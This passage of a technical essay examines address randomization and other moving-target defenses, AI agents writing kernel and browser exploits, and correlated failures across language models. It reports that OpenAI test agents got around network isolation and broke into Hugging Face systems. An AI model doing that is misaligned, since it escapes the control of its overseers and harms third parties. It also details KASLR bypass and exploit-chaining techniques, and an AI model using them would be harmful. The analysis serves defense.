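Calif's exploit attacked the macOS kernel. Most operating systems protect their kernels with kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR), which loads the kernel at a random address each time the computer starts. On 64-bit Intel-type processors, Linux can load the kernel's code at only about 500 positions, which gives 9 bits of entropy, compared with the 16 bits that failed to protect Apache.

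Nine bits of randomness can still help, because a wrong guess about the kernel usually crashes the whole machine, which then restarts with a new layout. Apache replaced a crashed process at once and kept the same layout, so a wrong guess set the attacker back less.

How much KASLR helps depends on where the attacker is. A local attacker already runs code on the machine, as an ordinary user or through an app on a phone, and wants root (full administrator rights). A remote attacker can only send network traffic. KASLR hides the same addresses from both, but a local attacker shares a processor with the kernel and can time what the kernel does.

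### Timing forbidden addresses

The processor uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. Before 2018, Windows, Linux and macOS normally kept the kernel in every program's page tables, marked as off limits, because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. A program that tried to access a kernel address got an error whether or not anything was there.

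But the time this took could depend on whether the address was in use. The processor keeps recent translations in a small buffer. It may find the translation for an address in use there, but for an empty address it has to search the page tables again. A local attacker can therefore time each of the 500 positions repeatedly and look for the ones whose timing differs. Wrong guesses don't crash anything, so 9 bits of randomness offer almost no protection.

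Hund, Willems and Holz (2013), in *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR*, had a program access a forbidden address twice and timed how long the second error took. The measurements were noisy because the operating system had to handle each error. Two attacks published in 2016 avoided that handling. Gruss, Maurice and colleagues, in *Prefetch Side-Channel Attacks*, used an instruction that prompts the processor to load data early and never causes an error. Jang, Lee and Kim, in *Breaking Kernel Address Space Layout Randomization with Intel TSX*, used a processor feature that can undo a group of memory operations, so the processor canceled the forbidden access without involving the operating system. Their attack located the kernel on Windows, Linux and macOS in under a second, with almost perfect accuracy.

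### Separate page tables

In *KASLR is Dead: Long Live KASLR*, Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017) proposed KAISER, a defense that gives each program two sets of page tables. The full set is active only while the kernel is running. The program itself runs with a set that leaves out nearly all of the kernel, so timing a kernel address reveals nothing. They measured an average slowdown of 0.28 percent.

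Linux adopted a version of KAISER, called kernel page-table isolation, in early 2018. The main reason was Meltdown, a processor flaw that let programs read the kernel's memory as well as locate it.

Isolation did not end timing attacks. A small piece of the kernel has to stay in the program's page tables because the processor needs it to enter the kernel. In Linux, that piece was a fixed distance from the rest of the kernel's code, so the EntryBleed attack, made public in 2022, could time accesses to it and calculate where the rest was. Linux also turns isolation on by default only for processors with the Meltdown flaw. Newer processors don't have the flaw, so the older timing attacks may work on them.

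Timing leaks of this kind were still useful in 2026. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) describes an exploit for a flaw that had been in every major Linux distribution since 2011, and lists a "Prefetch ASLR Leak" among the exploit's techniques. The exploit gave an ordinary user root 97 percent of the time, and Google paid the company $92,337 for it.

Another attack, KernelSnitch, doesn't involve page tables. It measures how long the kernel takes to search its own data structures, a time that depends on what they contain. Maar's *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks* develops this into a way to find the addresses of objects on the kernel's heap, and evaluates it on nine systems, including Ubuntu, Fedora and a Pixel 8a phone. KAISER can't prevent this, because the attacker is timing the kernel's own work.

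### Kernel data at a fixed address

Sometimes a local attacker doesn't need to time anything. Linux keeps a linear map, a region of kernel addresses that mirrors all physical memory in order. The kernel's data therefore has two addresses, a random one and another in the linear map. *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025), from Google's Project Zero vulnerability research team, showed that the linear map starts at the same address on every boot of an Android phone with an Arm processor.

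Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical location every time, so an attacker can calculate the linear-map address of any kernel data in advance. On a Pixel 9, for example, the text naming the program that the kernel runs to load a module was at the same linear-map address after a restart.

The attacker can't run code through the linear map, so it provides no gadgets. But many kernel exploits only need to change data, and the map allows that.

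Some other phones, such as the Samsung S25, do load the kernel at a random physical location, but this gives limited protection. Project Zero ran a program that took up about 5 gigabytes of memory on a Samsung S23, and repeated this over 100 restarts. The program controlled certain physical pages every time, so an attacker could put forged kernel data in one of them and know its address.

Linux developers had stopped randomizing the linear map on these processors to leave room for memory added while the system is running. They could have supported both features but decided it wasn't worth the engineering effort. When Project Zero reported the two problems, the Linux kernel team and the Pixel team each replied that the behavior was intended.

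The same researcher had written in 2022 that KASLR was probably "no longer an effective mitigation against local attackers". In the 2025 post, the researcher stood by this but called the developers' attitude too fatalistic. KASLR still makes remote attacks on the kernel harder. Neither Project Zero nor Google's threat intelligence group had seen a real attack on Android that used a hardware timing leak to bypass it, perhaps partly because attackers had easier ways around it.

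### AI agents against ordinary ASLR

Finding a leak and combining it with other flaws used to take an expert days or weeks. In January 2026, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* tested whether AI agents (models that can write code, run it and try again) could do this kind of work.

The target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, received a flaw that QuickJS's developers didn't know about, so there was no published exploit to copy. Heelan varied the defenses, the exploit's allowed assumptions about memory, and the goal, such as opening a command prompt or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

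Most of the tasks took less than an hour. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file while ASLR and W^X were turned on. A shadow stack, which keeps protected copies of return addresses, ruled out ordinary return-oriented programming, and a sandbox prevented QuickJS from starting a command prompt. Heelan had also removed all of QuickJS's own file-access functions. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with a chain of seven function calls that ran as the program exited. That run cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents working in parallel.

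ASLR was not much of an obstacle, because both agents turned the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory at will. They could then look up addresses, as the browser script of Snow and colleagues did in 2013. The experiment shows that the agents could build such a tool themselves, but it doesn't show that they could have succeeded without a leak.

Heelan also cautioned that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS. The agents used known gaps in the defenses, as human exploit writers usually do, and found no general way to break any defense. QuickJS runs outside the kernel, so the experiment tested ASLR but not KASLR.

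### Local attacks on Linux and a remote attack on FreeBSD

Three months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on Anthropic's tests of its model against real kernels with their normal defenses turned on. Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen local Linux exploits that chained two to four flaws.

KASLR was one reason Mythos Preview needed to chain flaws together. A flaw that lets an attacker overwrite kernel memory is of limited use if the attacker doesn't know where anything is. The model would use one flaw to learn an address and another to change the data that determined the user's rights. In one chain, it used the first flaw to get past KASLR, a second to read an important data structure and a third to write to memory that the kernel had already released. It also found a way past KASLR that involved no memory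 error, because the kernel exposed one of its own pointers to ordinary programs by design.

The model found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the kernel's layered defenses.

Mythos Preview did write a remote exploit for FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system. The exploit gave root to anyone on the internet who could reach a machine's file-sharing service. A 17-year-old flaw let the attacker write up to 304 bytes past the end of a buffer on the kernel's stack. The model split a chain of 20 gadgets across six network requests. The gadgets' addresses were predictable because FreeBSD doesn't randomize where its kernel loads.

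KASLR might explain why the model succeeded on FreeBSD and failed on Linux, but this wasn't a controlled comparison. The vulnerable FreeBSD function also had no stack canary, because the compiler setting protected only functions with a different type of buffer. The two systems had different flaws, and some of the Linux flaws may have been impossible to exploit under any conditions. The FreeBSD result was also only one described success. A controlled test would use the same flaw in the same kernel with KASLR on and off.

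The FreeBSD attack did depend on one unknown value. The server accepted the malicious request only if it carried an identifier based on the machine's ID and start time. Guessing the identifier could have taken 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) attempts. Mythos Preview found another request that made the server disclose its ID and approximate start time, which left only a few guesses. This information leak worked over a network but didn't reveal any memory addresses.

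### Turning the defenses on

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test in *ExploitGym*. They collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and in the Linux kernel. For each one, an agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to develop a working exploit. They first ran the tasks with the main defenses turned off, then repeated every successful one with the defenses on.

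For the kernel, these defenses were KASLR and a limit on user namespaces, a feature that lets ordinary users reach more of the kernel's code. Ordinary programs had ASLR and stack canaries, and V8 had ASLR and a heap sandbox. The table shows the number of successes with the defenses off, then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
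| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Four other models had a combined 38 successes without the defenses and none with the defenses on. Across all seven models, the defenses eliminated about four fifths of the successes overall and two thirds of those against the kernel.

This is good evidence that standard defenses still stop many AI-written exploits, but it doesn't show how much KASLR contributed. Limiting user namespaces can make a flaw unreachable whether or not addresses are randomized. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since an agent that succeeded once might fail on a second attempt under the same conditions. Two hours was also a tight limit, since with six hours and the defenses off, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits near the end.

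The agents that got past randomization mostly used familiar methods. Against ASLR, they overwrote only part of a pointer or guessed a few low bits. Against KASLR, they used side channels or changed text that tells the kernel which program to run, as in the Pixel example. Their ability to choose a suitable method for each flaw mattered more than any new idea.

In its best-documented exploit, GPT-5.4 started with an input that crashed only a testing version of V8 and developed it into a complete takeover of the release version, with ASLR and the sandboxes turned off. The exploit stopped working when Wang and colleagues turned these defenses on. ASLR kept the agent from working out the pointers it needed, and the sandboxes blocked later steps.

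### 948 local exploits

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a much larger experiment. In a single run costing $1.2 million, an automated system confirmed 948 flaws that let a local Linux user gain root, and wrote a patch for each. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) put the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and reported that the agents had built working exploits for all of them.

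The system identified 1,724 flaws and could exploit a little over half of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). It also used at least 10 previously unknown techniques. This went further than Heelan's agents, which had relied on known gaps ten months earlier, although a new technique isn't necessarily a general way around a defense.

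These numbers don't show how many of the exploits had to get around KASLR, or how they did it. They do suggest that needing a second flaw no longer hinders a well-funded local attacker much, because such an attacker can find hundreds of flaws. The patches may matter more than the exploits, because a patch removes the flaw for both local and remote attackers, whatever they know about the kernel's layout.

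### Is KASLR friction or a barrier?

Carlini and colleagues distinguished defenses that work through friction, by making an attack tedious, from those that impose hard barriers. They expected friction to become much less useful because models get through tedious steps quickly when run at scale. They listed KASLR and W^X as hard barriers.

KASLR provides no protection once the attacker knows the kernel's address, whereas W^X still works if the attacker knows every address. Attackers can get around W^X by reusing existing code or changing the page tables, but knowing a secret doesn't help them break the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable.

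Carlini and colleagues described in detail two exploits in which Mythos Preview dealt with kernel address randomization. Both used flaws that Linux had already patched, and both needed a network permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users.

- One started with a flaw that revealed a single byte of released memory. Mythos Preview developed this into a way to read almost any kernel address. It then read a processor table that Linux keeps at a fixed address and found a pointer to the kernel's code there. Subtracting a known distance gave the kernel's location. The exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.
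- The other started with a flaw that changed individual bits at a fixed distance from a buffer. Mythos Preview arranged memory so that a page table was in the right place, then changed the bit that made a protected page writable. That page belonged to a program that runs as root, so the model could replace its code. The attack didn't need to know where the kernel was. It took half a day and cost under $1,000.

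In the terms used by Evans and colleagues, the first exploit is a probing attack and the second is circumvention. More entropy would not have stopped either exploit.

People can write such exploits too. *Big Fish* (Griffiths, 2026) describes how Calif went from local user to root on OpenBSD, which rearranges the parts of its kernel at every boot. The attack used two flaws, one of them 37 years old, but no information leak. It changed the page tables and overwrote a kernel pointer whose position was predictable.

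KASLR mostly just slows down a local attacker. It often forces the attacker to find one more flaw or run a timing loop, and AI makes both easier. It comes closer to blocking a remote attacker who has no leak, because that attacker can't time the kernel's page tables or read the pointers the kernel exposes to local programs. Extra effort doesn't help the remote attacker unless it uncovers a leak that works from outside.

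*PwnEscape* (Yibelo, 2026) describes such a leak, a Linux flaw that let a guest virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud company rents out, read the memory of the physical machine hosting it. A guest, much like a remote attacker, is supposed to be isolated from the host's kernel. An automated research system first found a way to read 32 bytes, which was eventually developed into a full escape from the guest. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack read host memory in the live service of the cloud company Vercel, but ran code on the host only in lab tests.

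### What a wrong guess still costs

Heelan also distinguished between searches an agent can do offline and those it must do on the real target, a distinction that is more useful for judging randomization. Writing an exploit is usually an offline search. The agent can crash its own copy of the target a million times, check automatically whether an attempt worked, and then use the solution. When the search has to take place on the real target, one wrong move can expose the attacker and end the operation. Heelan thought AI would be slower to take over these searches.

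With KASLR, too, an agent can find the flaws, prepare the gadgets and test the exploit offline, because the attacker's copy of the kernel matches the victim's in everything except the random address. The victim's machine picks that address when it starts, so work on another machine can't reveal it.

Working offline, the agent can build a leak into the exploit, so that the exploit reads the address when it runs. It can also make the exploit more reliable. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, pointed out that reliability matters a great deal in practice because an attacker may get only one attempt. They described a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that two human experts had dismissed as too complex.

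Without a leak, the attacker has to guess on the live machine. Assume that the exploit needs only the position of the Linux kernel's code, that each guess succeeds with probability 1/512, and that every wrong guess forces a restart with a new layout:

| Wrong guesses the defender tolerates | Chance that the attacker succeeds by the next guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 1.9% |
| 99 | 18% |
| 511 | 63% |

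An attacker guessing blindly needs 512 tries on average. If each restart takes a minute, that is about eight and a half hours of repeated crashes, which an administrator would probably notice. Nebula Security's exploit, which used a timing leak, worked 97 percent of the time. Being tireless helps an attacker find such a leak but doesn't improve the odds of a blind guess.

A patient agent might also do well at the live part of an attack. There was little public evidence about this when Heelan wrote in January. By the summer, according to Yibelo, OpenAI had disclosed that agents in its restricted test environments had got around their network isolation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents can evidently find their way through a live network, where they can learn from each step. But they learn almost nothing from a wrong guess about a kernel address, because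 the address changes at the next restart.

Blind guessing works better for an attacker who doesn't care which machines they take over. Someone who tries one guess on each of 10,000 vulnerable servers can expect to take over about 20 and crash most of the others, which would alert thousands of administrators.

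## Rotating between platforms and running several at once

Some defenders randomize larger things than memory addresses, such as a server's network address or the whole platform a program runs on. A defender with several variants of a system can rotate between them, running one at a time and replacing it after a while, or run them all at once on the same input while a monitor compares what they do.

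An attacker who can keep trying against a rotating system needs an input that defeats just one variant, because that variant will eventually come up. If the variants run in parallel and must all agree, the attacker needs a single input that defeats all of them. Adding a variant to a rotating system can therefore give a patient attacker another opening, but adding one to a parallel system can only make the attack harder.

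### What, when and how to move

Two surveys, *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) and *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019), classify these defenses by what they move, when they move it and how.

Address hopping changes a server's network address or the port number of one of its services. Attackers usually start by scanning a network to find out which machines are there and what they run, and each change makes part of what they learned obsolete. The software stays the same, so an old exploit works again as soon as the attacker finds the new address. Legitimate users also need a way to find the new address, so an attacker who can pose as one of them can follow the server.

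Platform migration moves a running program to a different operating system or type of processor. A research system called Talent pauses the program, saves its state in a portable form, and resumes it on the next platform. An exploit written for one platform may fail on the next.

The system can rotate on a schedule or in response to events, just as a memory layout can be redrawn. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the choice of the next configuration must be partly random, because a patient attacker would learn any fixed sequence. Okhravi, Rabe and colleagues (2013) write in *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets* that an attacker may be able to stop the rotation, for example by giving the system a bad configuration.

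Most operating systems include ASLR, but an organization that wants network rotation has to set it up on its own network. Sengupta and colleagues graded network defenses by maturity, from mathematical analysis and simulation to commercial products. Large-scale deployment was still a goal in 2019, and they presented test networks and case studies to guide it.

Researchers have tested rotation on purpose-built networks. In *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses* (2016), Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues ran two network defenses against an attack that spread between machines and stole data, and measured both the protection and the disruption to the network's normal work. *Multiple OS rotational environment an implemented Moving Target Defense* (2014) used standard attack tools and manual attacks against a system that rotated between operating systems, and found that more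 frequent rotation made attacks less likely to succeed.

Cho and colleagues also describe a study that asked 120 security experts about the cost and effectiveness of 39 moving target techniques. Address and instruction-set randomization ranked highest, and a form of network randomization ranked lowest. This is weak evidence because the study collected opinions and judged effectiveness only by how much work a defense makes for the attacker. The high rank of instruction-set randomization is also surprising, given its cost.

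### When rotation helps the attacker

Suppose a defender has five platforms and an attacker can exploit one of them, but the defender doesn't know which. If the defender picks one platform at random and keeps it, the system is vulnerable with probability 1/5. If the defender picks again at random for each of ten periods, the probability that the weak platform runs at least once is

1 − (4/5)^10 ≈ 0.89

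Ruling out immediate repeats, as many systems do, raises this to 94 percent. In every case, the system spends an average of one fifth of its time on the weak platform. Rotation makes it nearly certain that the system will be vulnerable at some point, whereas without rotation there is a one-in-five chance that it is vulnerable all the time.

That is a bad tradeoff against an attacker who needs control only for a moment, but a good one against an attacker who needs uninterrupted control for several periods. If only one platform is vulnerable and the system never runs the same platform twice in a row, the second kind of attacker can never succeed.

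Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, tested this by using Talent to move a program among five platforms: four versions of Linux, and FreeBSD. The program stayed on each platform for 40 to 60 seconds. They used two real exploits that disabled a platform by crashing or overloading it, and that together worked on three of the five. Each exploit reached every platform in the pool at once, including the idle ones, and a compromised platform stayed compromised. For each pool size, the team ran 300 trials of 15 minutes and measured the share of time during which the attacker had already been in control for longer than a goal duration T.

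Adding platforms to the rotation helped the attacker for goals between 60 and 120 seconds and helped the defender for longer ones. The team called the results "completely perplexing" and at first suspected a mistake.

A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that the attacker has both exploits from the start and that the rotation never picks the same platform twice in a row. The table gives the share of time spent in a long enough run of weak platforms.

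| Weak platforms in a row that the attacker needs | Rotation between two of the five, chosen at random | Rotation among all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 19% |
| 5 | 30% | 11% |

With two platforms, there is a 30 percent chance that both are weak, which gives the attacker permanent control. Otherwise the attacker never gets two weak platforms in a row. With all five in use, runs of weak platforms are common but usually short.

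Okhravi and colleagues concluded that an attacker whose goal takes much less time than one stay on a platform wins if any platform is weak, while an attacker whose goal takes much longer wins only if all the platforms are weak. An attacker who steals data little by little doesn't need an unbroken run of time on weak platforms, so only the proportion of weak platforms matters. An attacker who needs one long enough run will eventually get it by chance if the rotation continues indefinitely and such a run is possible.

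Wiping each idle platform before using it again made the largest difference. The attacker's success at any goal that took longer than 60 seconds fell to zero, even when exploits came every 20 seconds on average, because the program never moved to a platform that was already compromised.

The same reasoning applies to a service that sends each query to an AI model picked at random. An attacker who wants a single forbidden answer needs only one brief success. If one model in five would give that answer, at least one of ten tries will succeed 89 percent of the time. Random routing is more promising when the attacker has to control an AI agent through many consecutive steps. But text written by a manipulated model may mislead the next model if it stays in the conversation, so the service would need some equivalent of wiping the platform.

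### Two variants and no secret

Running platforms in parallel can be worse than rotating them if the variants decide by majority vote. Okhravi and colleagues also ran three platforms at once from their pool of five, three of which were weak. In 7 of the 10 possible combinations, at least two of the three running platforms were weak, so an attacker whose goal took little time did better than against a single platform. The table repeats this calculation for a rule that all three must agree, and for a pool with only one weak platform. It assumes that the attacker can use every exploit at the same time.

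| What the attacker must defeat | Chance of success, three of five weak | Chance of success, one of five weak |
|---|---|---|
| One platform picked at random | 60% | 20% |
| Most of three running together | 70% | 0% |
| All three running together | 10% | 0% |

Voting favors whichever kind of platform is in the majority, weak or strong. Requiring full agreement is safer, but it lets an attacker stop the service by making one platform disagree. If three of five platforms are weak, any three running together include at least one that the attacker can disrupt.

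These figures still depend on which platforms happen to be weak. In 2006, Cox, Evans and colleagues described in *N-Variant Systems* how to build two variants of a program so that no attack in a whole class can defeat both at the same time. One variant used only addresses starting with the bit 0, the other used only addresses starting with 1, and both received every input.

Suppose an attack makes the program use a complete address that the attacker supplied. If the address starts with 0, the attack may work in the first copy, but the second crashes because the address is invalid there. If it starts with 1, the first copy crashes. The monitor detects the crash and restarts both copies.

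The monitor compares the copies whenever they make a system call, a request for the operating system to do something such as read a file or send data. The first copy to make a call waits for the other. If the other copy makes the same request, the system carries it out once and gives both copies the result. A compromised copy therefore can't send anything out before the monitor has checked the other copy.

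The defense can work even if the attacker knows both layouts exactly, because no single address is valid in both. It depends on no secret, so attacks that read or guess a random layout gain nothing. Its guarantee holds only if normal inputs keep the copies in matching states and any input that compromises one copy causes a detectable failure in the other. Cox and colleagues said that the first condition usually could not be fully proved for real programs. They relied partly on informal arguments and partly on the comparisons at system calls.

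They also built a version of instruction-set randomization that doesn't rely on a secret. Each of the two copies accepts only instructions marked with its own tag, 10101010 or 01010101. Both copies receive the same injected code, which can't have the right tag for both.

Running two copies of a program slows a busy machine considerably. When the Apache web server was lightly loaded, the two address variants took about 18 percent longer to respond than the original. At full load, they took nearly twice as long and handled 48 percent less data, while the tagged variants handled 63 percent less. Most of the slowdown comes from computation, because both copies do all of it, while the system performs each input or output operation only once.

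Several kinds of attack still get through or cause trouble:

- An overflow that relies only on the distance between two items in memory works in both copies, because that distance is the same.
- A partial overwrite can leave the first bit of an address intact and change the rest, producing a valid address in each copy.
- Threads and signals can make the copies behave differently at slightly different moments. This can cause false alarms, or let an attacker push the copies into different states and then attack one of them.
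- An attacker who can't take control can still trigger one restart after another.

Combining the address and tag defenses takes three copies instead of two, because each defense needs a pair of copies that differ only in the property it varies.

A system that acts only when several AI models all approve can work in a similar way. Cox and colleagues could rule out one kind of joint failure because they knew exactly which property the attack depended on and gave it opposite values in the two copies. Separately trained models offer no such guarantee, because they may differ in many ways and still have the same weakness.

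### Programs written separately still fail together

Copies made by a compiler also share the program's logic, so a malicious database command that works on one works on the other. Evans and colleagues note that varying a program's higher-level behavior usually takes manual work, and that the resulting security is much harder to reason about. Cox and colleagues suggest adding a different web server as a third variant, which might catch some of these attacks.

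That idea comes from N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. If the programs fail independently and each fails on one input in 1,000, a given pair fails together on one input in a million.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but on some inputs eight of the 27 failed together.

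In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students working separately wrote programs for the same problem. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

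*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It had 23 models write programs in three languages from the same specification, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Over half of these never failed in a million trials. The others had 429 shared failures, far more than the 115 expected.

Twenty-one programs failed at least once. They form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, including many pairs whose programs were written by different companies' tools. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

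Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but when two programs in a group had the geometric error, all the failures from that error remained.

This is good evidence that voting protects against accidents. But an attacker can choose the inputs, and one who knew about the geometric error could send only those that trigger it, making the vote wrong every time. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a group of AI models would resist someone searching for their shared weaknesses.

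### Language models make many of the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

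More recent work found even stronger agreement on some tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

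Adding models does little once their errors are strongly correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of N equally reliable voters, each right with probability p, as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks toward zero as N grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Dividing N by 1 + (N − 1)ρ gives the number of independent voters that would do as well.

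The same correction applies to averaged forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1.3.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

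Chen points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right when every answer is wrong. In a separate test with 15 models, programs trained to pick the best model for each query did almost no better than always using the single best model. Random routing would be less accurate because it would often send queries to weaker models.

Shared weaknesses have opposite effects on random routing and required agreement. Suppose each of five models has a 10 percent chance of being vulnerable to a particular attack. The table compares independent weaknesses with identical ones.

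| Defense | Attack eventually works, independent weaknesses | Attack eventually works, identical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random routing, with unlimited tries | 41% | 10% |
| All five models must agree | 0.001% | 10% |

If the models' weaknesses are independent, random routing is worse than a single model against an attacker who keeps trying, while requiring the models to agree is far better. If the weaknesses are identical, neither approach makes any difference. Real models are somewhere in between, so requiring agreement should help, but much less than it would if their weaknesses were independent.

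None of these studies measured deliberate attacks. A model that gets a legal question wrong may still refuse a dangerous request, and two models that fail on the same math problem may give different wrong answers, which a monitor would detect. To estimate the benefit of requiring agreement, a defender would have to measure how often a single attack, including one designed against the whole group, makes all the models fail in the same way.

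Choosing models from different companies is not enough to keep this rate low. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) observes that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models, and test on the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring how independent the models are and repeating the measurement after every update. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt, but combining models still gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent. Even models that make very different errors would all follow a faulty instruction in a shared specification.

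Requiring agreement also blocks more harmless requests. If five models each wrongly reject 2 percent of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the system rejects almost 10 percent of them. The more their errors overlap, the closer that figure gets to 2 percent.

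## Image classifiers that randomize their input or their weights

Image classifiers are neural networks that assign a label to a picture, and researchers have measured deliberate attacks on them for years. An adversarial example is a picture that a network mislabels after changes too small for people to notice. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a king penguin that a network labeled a chihuahua after small changes to the pixels.

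A deployed classifier is usually a static AI system, so an attacker with a copy can prepare the altered picture in advance. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error L. The simplest attack then changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

A common limit for ε is 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Stronger, iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

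An attack made for one network often works on another, which researchers call transfer. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on many of the same features, so a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. *MTDeep* (2017), which proposed switching between networks as a defense, measured how much transfer depends on the networks' similarity. VGG-16 correctly labeled 21.7 percent of pictures altered to fool it, 26.9 percent of those altered to fool its close relative VGG-19, and between 36.6 and 44.2 percent of those altered to fool each of four less similar networks.

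Transfer lets an attacker practice on one network and attack another, much as exploit writers practiced on their own copy of a program. But iterative attacks often transfer poorly because they fit the details of one network so closely. The first well-known randomized defense took advantage of this.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues randomized the input picture and left the network unchanged. They enlarged each 299-by-299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels on each side, then placed it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 background. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, or less than 14 bits of entropy.

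They tested it on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using only those that their networks had originally labeled correctly. One network, Inception-v3, still labeled 97.3 percent correctly with the random layers added. The table shows its accuracy under attack. Without the defense, the single-step attack reduced accuracy to 33 percent and the iterative one to 0.

| What the attacker prepared for | Accuracy, single-step attack | Accuracy, iterative attack |
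|---|---|---|
| The original network | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| 21 patterns at once | 32.8% | 62.9% |

Small shifts in an image's position could weaken iterative attacks. In one test with four possible positions, each one pixel from the next, an iterative attack prepared for three of them still left the network 70 percent accurate on the fourth. Combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, the defense came second of 107 in a 2017 competition, where it faced 156 attacks. The same network without the random layers ranked 56th.

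The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because accuracy against the iterative attack fell by a third when the attacker prepared for 21 patterns instead of one. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never reach a solution.

### Attacking the average

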